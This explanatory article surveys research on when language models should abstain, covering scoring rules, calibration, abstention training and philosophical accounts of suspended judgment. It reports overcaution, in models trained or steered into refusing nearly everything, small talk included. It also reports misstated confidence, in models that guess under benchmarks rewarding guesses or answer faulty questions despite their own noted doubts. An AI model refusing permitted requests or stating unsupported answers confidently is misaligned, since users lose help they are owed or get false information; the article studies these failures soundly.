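| 50% | 10 | 2 | 100% | 20% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 8 | 1 | 80% | 12.5% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 95% | 2 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% prevents one error but loses five correct answers. The six extra abstentions add a penalty of 1.2 if α is 0.2, which is more than the penalty for the error they prevent, but only 0.3 if α is 0.05, which is less. In both columns the total penalty is lowest at the threshold that Chow's rule recommends, although with only ten questions, chance could have produced a different result.

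An error rate means little without the coverage, since a system that never answers makes no errors. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) calculate a system's average score by multiplying its coverage by the difference between its accuracy on the questions it answers and the threshold. At the 80% threshold in the table, the system has 80% coverage and 87.5% accuracy, so it scores 0.8 × (0.875 − 0.8), or 0.06 per question. If accuracy on the answered questions falls below the threshold, the score is negative and the system would do better to abstain every time.

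A system that is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones can answer more questions with a lower error rate. Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to judge a language model's answers to trivia questions. Compared with a filter based on the model's own assessment of its answers, the component raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate from 23.0% to 14.5%.

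### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the same reasoning to the tests that developers use to compare models. They trace hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence, partly to the early stage of training, when a model learns to continue text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, even when the text contains no errors.

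Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being correct earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero, even if the guess is a random birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. In Chow's terms, α is 1 on these tests, so the threshold is zero.

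"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used tests and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies on a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair reply containing factual errors.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the argument published in *Nature* in April 2026, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors. When instructed always to guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini therefore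 ranked lower in the first comparison because it abstained, not because it had learned fewer answers.

The mathematical point is hard to dispute, but it concerns only what the scoring rewards. Kalai and colleagues also claim that this reward helps keep models guessing. Whether it does depends on how much developers train and select models for high scores on these tests. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its tendency to abstain lowered its accuracy score, so developers can resist the pressure.

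### Stating the threshold in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 version mistakenly gives it as 2.) An answer with probability p of being correct then earns p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, points on average. That is 0.2 when p is 0.8, 0 when p is 0.75, and −0.2 when p is 0.7, so abstaining scores better on average when p is below 0.75.

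This is Chow's rule on a different scale. Compared with a correct answer, "I don't know" loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + t/(1 − t), which equals 1/(1 − t). Jiang points out that dividing these losses by 1/(1 − t) gives Chow's losses. The loss is then 1 for an error and 1 − t for abstaining, so α = 1 − t. The *Nature* version uses another equivalent scale, which gives credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors. The table shows all three at t = 0.75.

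| Scale | Correct answer | No answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's costs, α = 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Points with a penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Points with credit for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

In every row, giving no answer is a quarter as bad as giving a wrong one.

Exams for people have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues mention India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. On a question with five options, a penalty of a quarter of a point sets the confidence threshold t at 20%, which is the chance that a random guess is right. Random guessing then gains a student nothing on average, unless they can first rule out an option.

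Kalai and colleagues add that tests, including existing ones, should state the confidence threshold for answering in the model's instructions. A hidden penalty for wrong answers favours whichever model happens to be about as cautious as the test's designer wanted. If the penalty is stated, a single model could do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains.

The *Nature* version tests a precaution on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, in which each model answers every SimpleQA question twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. With no scoring rule stated, the precaution reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point per error, it improved every model's score, and GPT-5's average rose from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question. The models also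 abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the precaution, all four scored below zero at thresholds of 75% and 90%, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A model may abstain more under the new instructions without following the threshold. Moon (2026) tested this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* on 12 versions of open models from four families, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

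Without the extra line, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. Some declined a question at a low threshold and then answered it at a higher one. A system following the rule would not do this if its confidence stayed the same. One version was inconsistent in this way on up to 40% of the questions.

Moon also removed the need to estimate confidence by giving the models a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the scoring rule, then asking whether to give the answer or abstain. The models still barely responded to the threshold. They therefore failed to compare two numbers in the prompt, in addition to misjudging what they knew.

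Larger models adjust more to a stated threshold, though imperfectly. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o still abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

Kalai and colleagues want the scoring to influence how developers build models and do not claim that existing models already follow it, so these results don't refute them. But the results mean that a rise in abstention is weak evidence of success. A tester also needs to vary the threshold and check which questions the model stops answering.

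### When confidence is unreliable

Chow's rule gives the choice with the least expected harm if the system's confidence is usable, someone knows how much harm a wrong answer and an abstention would each cause, and all of that harm falls on one party. Any of these conditions can fail when a language model is in use.

Suppose the penalty for abstaining, α, is 0.2, and a system reports 90% confidence on a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Under the rule, the system answers these questions, with an expected penalty of 0.4 each, twice the penalty for abstaining. If the system is consistently overconfident in this way, engineers can measure the error on questions with known answers and replace 90% with 60% before applying the threshold.

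However, calibration alone is not enough for deciding when to abstain. A system that reports 70% confidence on every question and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Any confidence threshold will therefore make it answer either every question or none.

A correction that works on one set of questions may also fail on another. Terven and colleagues fitted theirs to one set of trivia questions and applied it unchanged to a second dataset, NQ-Open. Their trained component still did better there than the simpler filter, but worse than never answering.

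The rule can also fail if the correct answer isn't among the options. Schuster describes a program that identifies dog breeds and receives a picture of a cat. If the program must divide 100% among its breeds, one may get more than 80%, and under the rule the program will then name that breed. Such a program needs a separate check for pictures unlike those it learned from.

### When nobody knows the costs

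The harm an error does depends on the question. Suppose that when the pharmacy's assistant abstains, the customer has to ask a member of staff, and count that trouble as 1 unit of harm. A wrong opening year does 2 units of harm, and a false assurance that a cough syrup contains no alcohol does 50. By the general form of the rule, the confidence threshold should be 50% for the year and 98% for the syrup. With a fixed threshold of 80%, the assistant would mistakenly withhold an answer about the year that it was 70% confident in and give an answer about the syrup that it was 90% confident in.

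Kalai and colleagues accept this. They consider it impractical to base a general test's penalties on real harms, because the harms vary with the problem, application and users. They also concede that users rarely state a threshold. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague. Any α between 0 and 1 is consistent with the ranking, so it doesn't determine a threshold.

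Even when nobody specifies how bad abstaining is compared with answering wrongly, a model's behaviour implies a ratio between the two. According to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B became more likely to abstain than to answer when its confidence fell below 38.6%, although the prompt stated no threshold. It behaved as though abstaining were about 61% as bad as an error. A threshold of 38.6% may suit a trivia quiz, but it is far too low for questions about medicines.

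Designers can fix the program's coverage, the share of cases it answers, instead of setting a penalty for abstaining. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) does this for programs that rank pairs of items, because the right penalty is hard to specify. A clinic whose specialists have time to review 20% of scans could set coverage at 80%. The drawback is that the program will still answer 80% of the time when the scans are unusually difficult.

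### When different people bear the costs

Even if everyone agrees on how much harm a wrong answer does, the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit from guessing. On a test that doesn't penalise errors, the developer benefits from every lucky guess. When the same model guesses in ordinary use, the user suffers most of the harm from wrong guesses.

A deployer may have the opposite incentive. Suppose a wrong answer means a loss of 10 for the customer and another 10 for the pharmacy, because the customer may sue. Getting no answer means a loss of 4 for the customer but only 0.5 for the pharmacy. Chow's rule then gives a threshold of 60% for the customer and 95% for the pharmacy. If the assistant is 80% confident, the customer is better off getting the answer, but the pharmacy is better off withholding it.

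Adding the pharmacy's and the customer's losses gives 20 for an error and 4.5 for an abstention. The threshold is then 77.5%, so the assistant would answer. But the sum treats a loss to the pharmacy as equal to a loss to the customer, and the rule doesn't justify this. Who should set the loss values depends on what developers and deployers owe the people who ask.

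## How language models are made to abstain

A language model doesn't apply Chow's rule, or any other rule for holding back doubtful answers, unless somebody builds one in. The pharmacy could do this by adding an instruction to the assistant's prompt, or by running a separate program that blocks low-confidence answers. The model's developer can also train the model to decline without an instruction or a separate program.

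### An instruction in the prompt

The easiest method is for the deployer to add a sentence or two before the user's question, telling the model that it may abstain. The model then generates its reply as usual. The instruction makes "I don't know" a more probable continuation, but the system doesn't calculate how likely the answer is to be right.

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, measured the effect of instructing a model to answer if a question gave enough information and to abstain if it did not. They tested Qwen3, a family of open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Of the 744 test questions, 404 had no answer as worded. The version with 4 billion parameters declined 47% of those 404 without the instruction and 75% with it, and its accuracy on the answerable questions hardly changed.

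*Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for an abstention instruction given to GPT-5.1 on other questions, which came with passages of text. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against evidence, the instruction made the model far too cautious. The share of non-answers rose from 32% to 84%, and accuracy fell from 63% to 40%. On FaithEval, where none of the passages supported an answer and the model should always have abstained, the share of non-answers rose only from 5% to 39%.

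Later training can also weaken a model's response to an instruction to abstain. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, tested a model with 14 billion parameters before and after ordinary training in mathematics. Before the training, the instruction raised the share of unanswerable questions the model declined from 39% to 60%, but afterwards only from 45% to 50%. A deployer who has tuned an instruction for one version of a model therefore needs to test it again on the next.

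### A threshold outside the model

A separate program can instead decide whether to abstain. It takes the question and the model's draft answer and estimates the probability that the draft is right. The user receives the draft if the estimate is above a threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of making the estimate.

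The simplest estimate of a model's confidence averages the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens in its answer. This takes almost no extra computation, but it partly measures how predictable the wording is, since a model can give a fact high probability overall and still divide that probability among several phrasings. Another estimate is the probability the model gives to "true" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true.

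A third approach compares repeated samples. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant answers the question about the branch's opening year ten times. A program groups the answers by meaning, so that "1998" and "it opened in 1998" count as the same, and then calculates the entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group, and the sum runs over the groups. Ten matching answers give an entropy of 0, a split of seven and three gives 0.61, and ten different years give 2.30. The program withholds the answer if the entropy exceeds a chosen limit. Researchers developed this measure, semantic entropy, in 2023 and 2024. It requires several times as much computation as a single answer, and it does not detect mistakes that the model makes consistently, as when an assistant that has confused two branches could give the same wrong year all ten times.

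The fourth approach is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Engineers mark a set of answers right or wrong, record the model's activity for each one, and train the classifier to predict the mark. Running the probe adds very little computation, but training it requires marked answers. A probe also needs access to the model's internals, which a deployer who rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

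A threshold is easy to change. The pharmacy could set a high one for questions about ingredients and a low one for questions about branches, and adjust either the next day without altering the model.

### Fine-tuning on "I don't know" examples

A model can be trained to output "I don't know" itself, so that no second program is needed to decide when to abstain. In R-Tuning (2024), an early method, engineers give the model every question in a training set and check its answers. They mark the questions it gets wrong as ones to decline, keep the answers to the rest, and train the model on the result.

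The weak point is the labels, which record what the model could answer when engineers tested it, before training changed it. Lucky guesses are also labeled as knowledge. Li, Zhou and colleagues add that a model can learn to decline the kinds of question it saw in training without learning to judge whether its reasoning is sound.

Zhang and colleagues found that R-Tuning did worse than a probe with a simple threshold. They trained three models with R-Tuning, tested them on three sets of factual questions, and recorded how many questions each model answered. They then added a probe to the same models as they were before R-Tuning, and set the threshold so that each model answered as many questions as its R-Tuned version. The R-Tuned models got 29.0% of their answers wrong, compared with 24.8% for the models with the probe.

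### Rewarding abstention over error

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels. The model writes several replies to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring replies more likely. The program scores new replies throughout training, so the scores reflect the model as it changes.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the usual training scheme, in which a correct answer earns a reward, an abstention earns nothing and an error incurs a fixed penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose the same scoring for tests, and here too the size of the penalty sets the confidence threshold. TruthRL, a well-known method of this kind, uses a penalty equal to the reward, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. Each penalty yields one trade-off between errors and coverage, so a developer who wants a different trade-off must train another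 model. Terven and colleagues try to avoid this by stating a threshold in each training question and making the penalty depend on it.

In practice, trained models don't abstain at the confidence thresholds their rewards imply. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of TruthRL with rewards of +0.5, 0 and −0.5 for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error. These rewards imply answering only when confidence exceeds 75%, 50% and 25% respectively, so the share of questions answered should have risen sharply from one version to the next. It varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. One model answered 72.7%, 72.7% and 73.9% of a set of trivia questions.

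Part of the explanation is that this training compares each reply's reward with the average for the same question. Suppose the model writes eight replies, of which two are right, one is wrong and five are abstentions. The average reward is 0.125, so training encourages the right answers, strongly discourages the wrong one and slightly discourages the abstentions. If all eight replies are abstentions, they all earn the average, and the model learns nothing from that question. Once the model declines every time, the reward therefore no longer pushes it to try again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces the collapse to such vanishing signals. The KL anchor is a second part of the training, meant to stop the model drifting too far from its original behaviour, and its signal vanishes too.

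Rewarding a language model for stating its confidence accurately can make it abstain on almost every problem. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports on a small Qwen3 model trained on mathematics with such rewards. The model abstained on 3% of problems before training and on about 99% after training with either of two standard scores. A likely reason is that a model's stated confidence is always accurate if it gives no answer and reports 0% confidence. With a third score, the model abstained on fewer than 1% of problems.

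*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search for information, using a reward for abstaining that varies by question. It first uses a version of the model that always answers to estimate p, the chance of getting each question right. In later training, a correct answer earns 1, an error earns 0 and an abstention earns 1 − p, with a deduction when the model abstains too often across a batch. If p is 0.8, abstaining earns 0.2 and answering earns 0.8 on average, so the model should answer. If p is 0.3, abstaining earns 0.7 and is the better choice.

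This discourages blanket refusal, but the threshold for answering does not depend on how harmful an error would be. Leaving the deduction aside, a model whose answers to a question were 30% reliable at the start must become more than 70% reliable before answering is better than abstaining, while one that started at 80% needs only 20%, even if a mistake would be equally harmful in both cases.

### Whether training to abstain is worth it

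A trained model and an outside threshold can be compared fairly only at equal coverage (the share of questions answered), as in the R-Tuning comparison above. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

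At equal coverage, a method can make fewer errors only by answering more accurately or by choosing better which answers to withhold. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model had answered 84.3% incorrectly. A threshold on semantic entropy, applied to the original model, did about as well at 84.6%, while simple token probabilities reached 59.5%. TruthRL still made fewer errors overall because its training had also improved its answers.

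Zhang and colleagues therefore trained each model only for accuracy, with 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, and used an external threshold to decide when to abstain. The table gives the average share of answers that were wrong, with coverage in each row matched to that of the method trained to abstain. UCPO is a 2026 method that adjusts its rewards during training to prevent collapse.

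| Method trained to abstain | Errors with that method | Original model with a probe | Accuracy-trained model with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The accuracy-trained models have a large advantage over R-Tuning and UCPO, but their advantage over TruthRL is doubtful. TruthRL made 1.5 percentage points more errors on average across three models, but that gap comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, and TruthRL did slightly better on the other two. All three models are small by current standards, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the questions had short factual answers.

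The evidence suggests that a good threshold does about as well as the best of these training methods, and the deployer can still adjust it afterwards. However, training for accuracy often made the model's own signs of confidence less informative. The probe still worked because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training, and a deployer who kept the old one could not assume it still worked.

### When a model overrides its own doubts

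Models that reason in writing sometimes identify a question as faulty and answer it anyway. In an example from Li and Gu, the rate for a 36-minute payphone call falls to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem never gives the initial rate. A typical Qwen3 model points this out within a few sentences, then assumes a rate, works through thousands of tokens of cases and states an exact price. When the reasoning of the 4-billion-parameter version identified such a gap in a question, the model still gave an unsupported answer 42.7% of the time.

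Li and Gu trained the model on this one problem. They made a frozen copy of it and gave the copy the abstention instruction. The model being trained received no instruction and wrote 32 attempts at the problem. At every token of every attempt, a program compared the two sets of probabilities for the next token. The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(v) ln [P(v)/Q(v)]

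P(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v, and Q(v) is the probability that the instructed copy gives to it. Suppose the model is at some point 80% likely to begin an assumption and 20% likely to say that the rate is missing, while the copy's probabilities are 30% and 70%. The divergence is then 0.53. It would be 0 if the two agreed. Li and Gu adjusted the model ten times to reduce the average divergence. They never told it that the problem was unanswerable.

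The next table gives the share of the 404 unanswerable questions on which each version abstained. The larger training set had 1,120 problems, some of them solvable.

| Parameters | No change | Instruction in the prompt | Trained on 1,120 problems | Trained on one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 53.5% | 69.6% | 67.1% | 64.1% |
| 4 billion | 47.0% | 74.8% | 76.7% | 86.1% |
| 8 billion | 47.8% | 78.7% | 79.0% | 85.9% |

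On the two larger models, training on the payphone problem alone worked better than training on a thousand problems. Li and Gu's explanation is that solvable problems teach almost nothing here, because the model and its instructed copy already agree about them. When they made the payphone problem solvable by restoring the missing rate and trained on that version, the improvement disappeared. Short examples with no mathematics worked almost as well as the original payphone problem, so the model had learned something more general than a rule about prices.

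The choice of example still matters. Some unanswerable problems produced no improvement, mainly intricate puzzles on which even the instructed copy hesitated. Li and Gu propose picking examples by how much the model and the copy disagree at the start. This filters out useless examples but is a poor way to find the best one, since the payphone problem gave the best result of those they tried and ranked only 541st of 599 on this measure.

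The training also lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on answerable questions from 90.6% to 87.1%, and the model began to decline 3.2% of them, having declined none before. Further training made it decline more of the difficult science questions, where not knowing the answer resembles not being given enough information. The method is also limited to bringing out a response that the instruction could already produce. The question about the pharmacy branch's opening year is complete, so the model would have to detect that it doesn't know the year. If it has no internal sign of this, the copy given the instruction will guess too, and training won't teach the model to decline.

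*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* describes a program that monitors a model's reasoning as it is generated, without changing the model. The program counts occurrences of 102 phrases of doubt, such as "impossible to determine", and every 250 tokens it divides the count by the length of the text so far. To set a limit, engineers run the model on sound problems and record the highest density of doubt in each run. With 99 runs and a 5% tolerance for false stops, the limit is the 95th value in ascending order. The program halts any later run that exceeds this limit, and the deployer decides whether the user then sees "I don't know" or a request for details.

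This works on any model whose provider shows the reasoning, and the engineers don't have to anticipate how questions might be faulty. But the 5% guarantee holds only if later sound questions resemble the ones in the 99 runs. If the engineers had used only arithmetic questions, a model that expresses more doubt about law than about arithmetic would be cut short too often on sound legal questions.

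Li, Zhou and colleagues intervened earlier in training, by having a model compare two written solutions to the same problem and pick the one with the more trustworthy reasoning. A stronger model judged each pair eight times to supply the reference verdict, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least five judgements agreed. After about 70,000 such comparisons, the model went through the usual training in mathematics. The 14-billion-parameter version then scored 2.2 points higher in mathematics than one trained without the comparisons, and 5.6 points higher on a measure that combines how many unanswerable questions a model declines with how often its abstentions are warranted.

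### Checking an answer against supplied evidence

Many assistants receive documents along with the question, such as a medicine leaflet. The model should abstain if the documents don't support an answer. One common check uses a second model to judge whether the passages contain enough information. Another samples several answers and compares them for agreement. Nguyen and colleagues argue that both can miss answers the model has taken from memory. For example, if the question is who runs Procter & Gamble and the passages discuss only its products, the company's name may lead the model to recall a name from training, perhaps an outdated one, and repeat it in every sample.

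The method uses a program to find the people, organisations, places and dates in the question and the passages, and consistently replace each with an invented one of the same type. The program makes three such copies, gives each to the model, and changes any invented names in the replies back to the originals. If at least two of the three replies match the model's answer to the original question, the system gives that answer. Otherwise it abstains. An answer drawn from the passages should stay the same under this test, whereas the model can't use what it learned in training to answer a question about an invented company.

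One test question asked what position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season. The passage said only that he had spent much of his career as a winger. All five ordinary samples gave "winger" as the answer, and the check for sufficient information also passed. When Bale was renamed, one copy produced "winger" and two produced replies that there was no information, so the system abstained.

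On the FaithEval questions, which have no supported answer, the renaming method made GPT-5.1 abstain 70% of the time, compared with 5% without it. The check for sufficient information did about as well, at 71%, but it also withheld half of the answers on MIRAGE, an ordinary set of questions. The best evidence for the renaming method is that it withheld only 0.5% there.

A more striking comparison deserves less weight because Nguyen and colleagues chose 200 unanswerable questions on which two of the methods, agreement between samples and the sufficiency check, favoured answering. Those two were therefore bound to do badly, and led to abstention in 9% and 11% of cases, compared with 71% for renaming. Four other methods, which had not influenced the choice of questions, led to abstention in between 18% and 31% of cases.

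The method works by replacing names, so it doesn't suit mathematics or general procedures, and it requires three extra replies for every question. It may also work less well when the model would make the same default guess for any name, as one of the Bale copies suggests. Suppose a customer asks whether a cough syrup contains alcohol and the leaflet doesn't include this information. A model that tends to answer "no" for any syrup would also answer "no" for an invented brand, so its guess would pass the test. The method can also make a model withhold a correct answer it remembers, because the test checks only whether the passages support the answer.

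### A default "can't answer" signal

Research on models' internal activity helps explain some of these failures. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They broke its internal activity into features, patterns that tend to appear with a recognisable concept, and traced which features strengthened or suppressed others.

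When the model was continuing text, it completed a sentence about the sport played by Michael Batkin, a name unknown to it, with "Pickleball", since a sport was the natural ending. When a user asked the same thing in a conversation, the model apologised and replied that it could find no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that produce this apology. The user-assistant conversation format activates these features whatever the question, so declining is in effect the default. Features for unfamiliar names increase their activation.

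A familiar name turns off the default. When the model was asked about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers became active and suppressed the "can't answer" group. The model replied "Basketball". When the researchers directly activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a sport seemingly at random. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

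The mechanism can lead a model to answer because it recognises a name, even when it doesn't know the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the features for known people and answers, and suppressing those features strongly enough made the model decline. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined without any intervention. Similarly, the pharmacy's assistant may be more likely to invent an opening year if the chain is a household name, although the chain's fame is no evidence of when the local branch opened.

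Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge limits to their explanation. Activating the "unknown name" features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the other changes worked only when they were much stronger than the natural activity. The paper also covers mainly cases where the technique worked, and it studies only one model.

The payphone problem shows a different fault. Li and Gu fitted a probe to the original 4-billion-parameter model's internal activity to distinguish solvable questions from unanswerable ones. Given one of each, the probe ranked them correctly about 96% of the time, and it did just as well on the trained model without refitting. The information was already present in the original model, and training changed only whether it affected the answer. In the Karpathy case, the internal signal was wrong, so making the model's answers follow it more closely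 would not have helped.

### One signal or several

Itai and colleagues looked for a single internal signal that stands for every reason to decline, which would be convenient for engineers. They used matched pairs of questions, with 64 pairs each for ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm. The questions in a pair share a template and differ only in the part that gives a reason to decline. For example, one question names *Pride and Prejudice* and the other names an invented novel.

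The researchers recorded the model's activity after it had read the last token of each question. In Qwen3-4B, the model they mainly used, this activity is a list of 2,560 numbers. They took the difference between the average list for questions that call for declining and the average list for the others, which gave a direction in the space of possible activity. To test whether the direction matters, they added it to the model's activity, and the model declined more often. Asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, the unaltered model answered 1940 and credited Senator Robert Dole, who was a teenager at the time. With the ambiguity direction added, it asked which bill the user meant.

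The three directions overlap only slightly. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the similarity was 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. These figures are small, but two random directions in a space of this size would usually have a similarity within 0.04 of zero. Pushing along one direction could also change how often the model declined for another reason. Itai and colleagues conclude that the three directions share a component and that each also has a distinct part.

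They studied only two small models. In their pairs for missing knowledge, swapping a real name for an invented one changes both whether the model recognises the name and whether it has the answer. The Karpathy case shows that a model can recognise a name without having the answer, so the direction may partly represent unfamiliarity with the name.

Lim and colleagues extracted a common direction from unsolvable mathematics problems, questions with false premises and passages that lacked the answer. Strengthening this direction made three models abstain on 88% to 93% of trivia questions that they had previously answered. The abstentions were often false statements. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, one model replied that there was no record of such a person, although Cleopatra had children with both men. Most of another model's replies that were counted as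 abstentions rejected the question's premise but still gave an answer of sorts, such as "no one".

The same change also made the models decline small talk. Lim and colleagues tried 50 casual conversation openers, which give no reason to abstain. The models normally declined 8% to 14% of them, but declined 64% to 90% with the signal raised. One model usually answered "Hey man, what's up?" by saying it was just there to help. After the change, it objected that there was no previous conversation or context. The signal therefore seems to represent a general tendency to withhold answers, and raising it makes a model decline more without making it better at recognising what it can't answer. Changes to abstention can also affect a model's safety refusals.

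## Whether abstaining amounts to suspending judgment

A person can lack an answer to a question without having any attitude towards it. Wagner (2024), in *Committing to Indecision*, gives the example of Satsuki, who knows that Saturn has several moons but has never wondered how many. She has no belief about the number and isn't undecided about it, though she would be if someone asked. Suspension of judgment is the neutral attitude of someone who has considered a question and neither believes nor disbelieves any answer to it, so Satsuki has not suspended judgment.

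The pharmacy's assistant differs from Satsuki because a customer has asked it the question. Whether its "I can't answer that" could express suspended judgment depends on what else suspension involves.

### Why having no belief is not enough

A person can consider a question and form no belief about the answer without suspending judgment. In *Suspended Judgment*, Friedman (2013) imagines two readers who wonder whether Friedman's mother served on the jury in a bank robbery trial in 1970. One realises that she has no evidence and suspends judgment. The other starts to think it through, but a plumber calls about his shower and he forgets the question before he has suspended judgment. Friedman concludes that suspension requires an attitude that represents the person's indecision.

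A confidence score alone, even one near 50%, does not amount to suspended judgment. Brössel and Eder explain why in *A Higher-Order Credal Account of Suspension (and Other Doxastic Attitudes)*. Suppose someone knows only that an urn contains marbles and that each is red or blue. They can reasonably suspend judgment on whether the next marble will be blue, whether the next ten will all be blue, and whether at least one of the ten will be. But if the draws are independent and the confidence for each is 50%, the confidence that all ten will be blue is about 0.1%, and the confidence that at least one will be is about 99.9%. No middling range includes all three values. Brössel and Eder therefore add an attitude towards one's own degrees of confidence to their account of suspension.

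### Four accounts of suspension

Friedman thinks that suspension is an attitude of its own kind, directed at a question. English grammar suggests this, since people believe *that* it will rain but suspend judgment about *whether* it will. In *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude* (2024), Friedman adds that someone who has never heard of sulphur can still suspend judgment about what the earth's core is made of. That person can't consider "sulphur" as an answer, so the attitude can't consist of a stance on every possible answer. Friedman also claims, in *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017), that people who suspend judgment have the question on their research agenda. They aim to answer it and are alert to relevant information, even when they aren't actively working on it.

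Raleigh argues in *Suspending is Believing* (2021) that suspending judgment about a claim means believing that you can't yet tell, on your evidence, whether it is true, and for that reason neither believing nor disbelieving it. He contrasts this with a simple creature that forms a belief when its evidence is strong and otherwise does nothing. The creature responds sensibly to evidence but has no opinion, not even a neutral one, on the questions it leaves alone.

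Raleigh's main argument against Friedman is that evidence can make suspension reasonable or unreasonable. The same is true of beliefs and guesses, which commit a person to a view of how things are, but not of hopes or wishes. If suspension involved no such commitment, it would be hard to explain why evidence should count for or against it. Raleigh accepts that this account makes suspension demanding. A toddler or a dog can be uncertain, but it would be odd to call either agnostic.

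According to Wagner, a person who is already undecided suspends judgment by committing to that indecision. Uriah, an amateur astronomer, has read several theories about what came before the Big Bang. None has convinced him, and he is still looking, so he is merely undecided. Agnes, a physicist, has concluded after decades of research that science will never settle the matter. She treats her indecision as the outcome of her inquiry and stops inquiring. Jane, a juror, leans towards a guilty verdict after the first of four witnesses but resolves to stay undecided until she has heard them all. Agnes and Jane have both suspended judgment, although only Agnes has closed the question.

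Crawford (2022), in *Suspending Judgment is Something You Do*, describes suspension as intentionally omitting to judge and denies that it is an attitude. McGrath, in *Being Neutral*, similarly uses "suspend" to mean putting off a judgment until some condition is met, and keeps "agnosticism" for the neutral attitude. People can be to blame for putting off a judgment, as in McGrath's example of a politician who suspends judgment on climate change to avoid pressure to act against donors' wishes.

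### Schuster's classification

Schuster asks whether machines that abstain do anything comparable to suspending judgment. The study covers classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers, but not systems that generate text.

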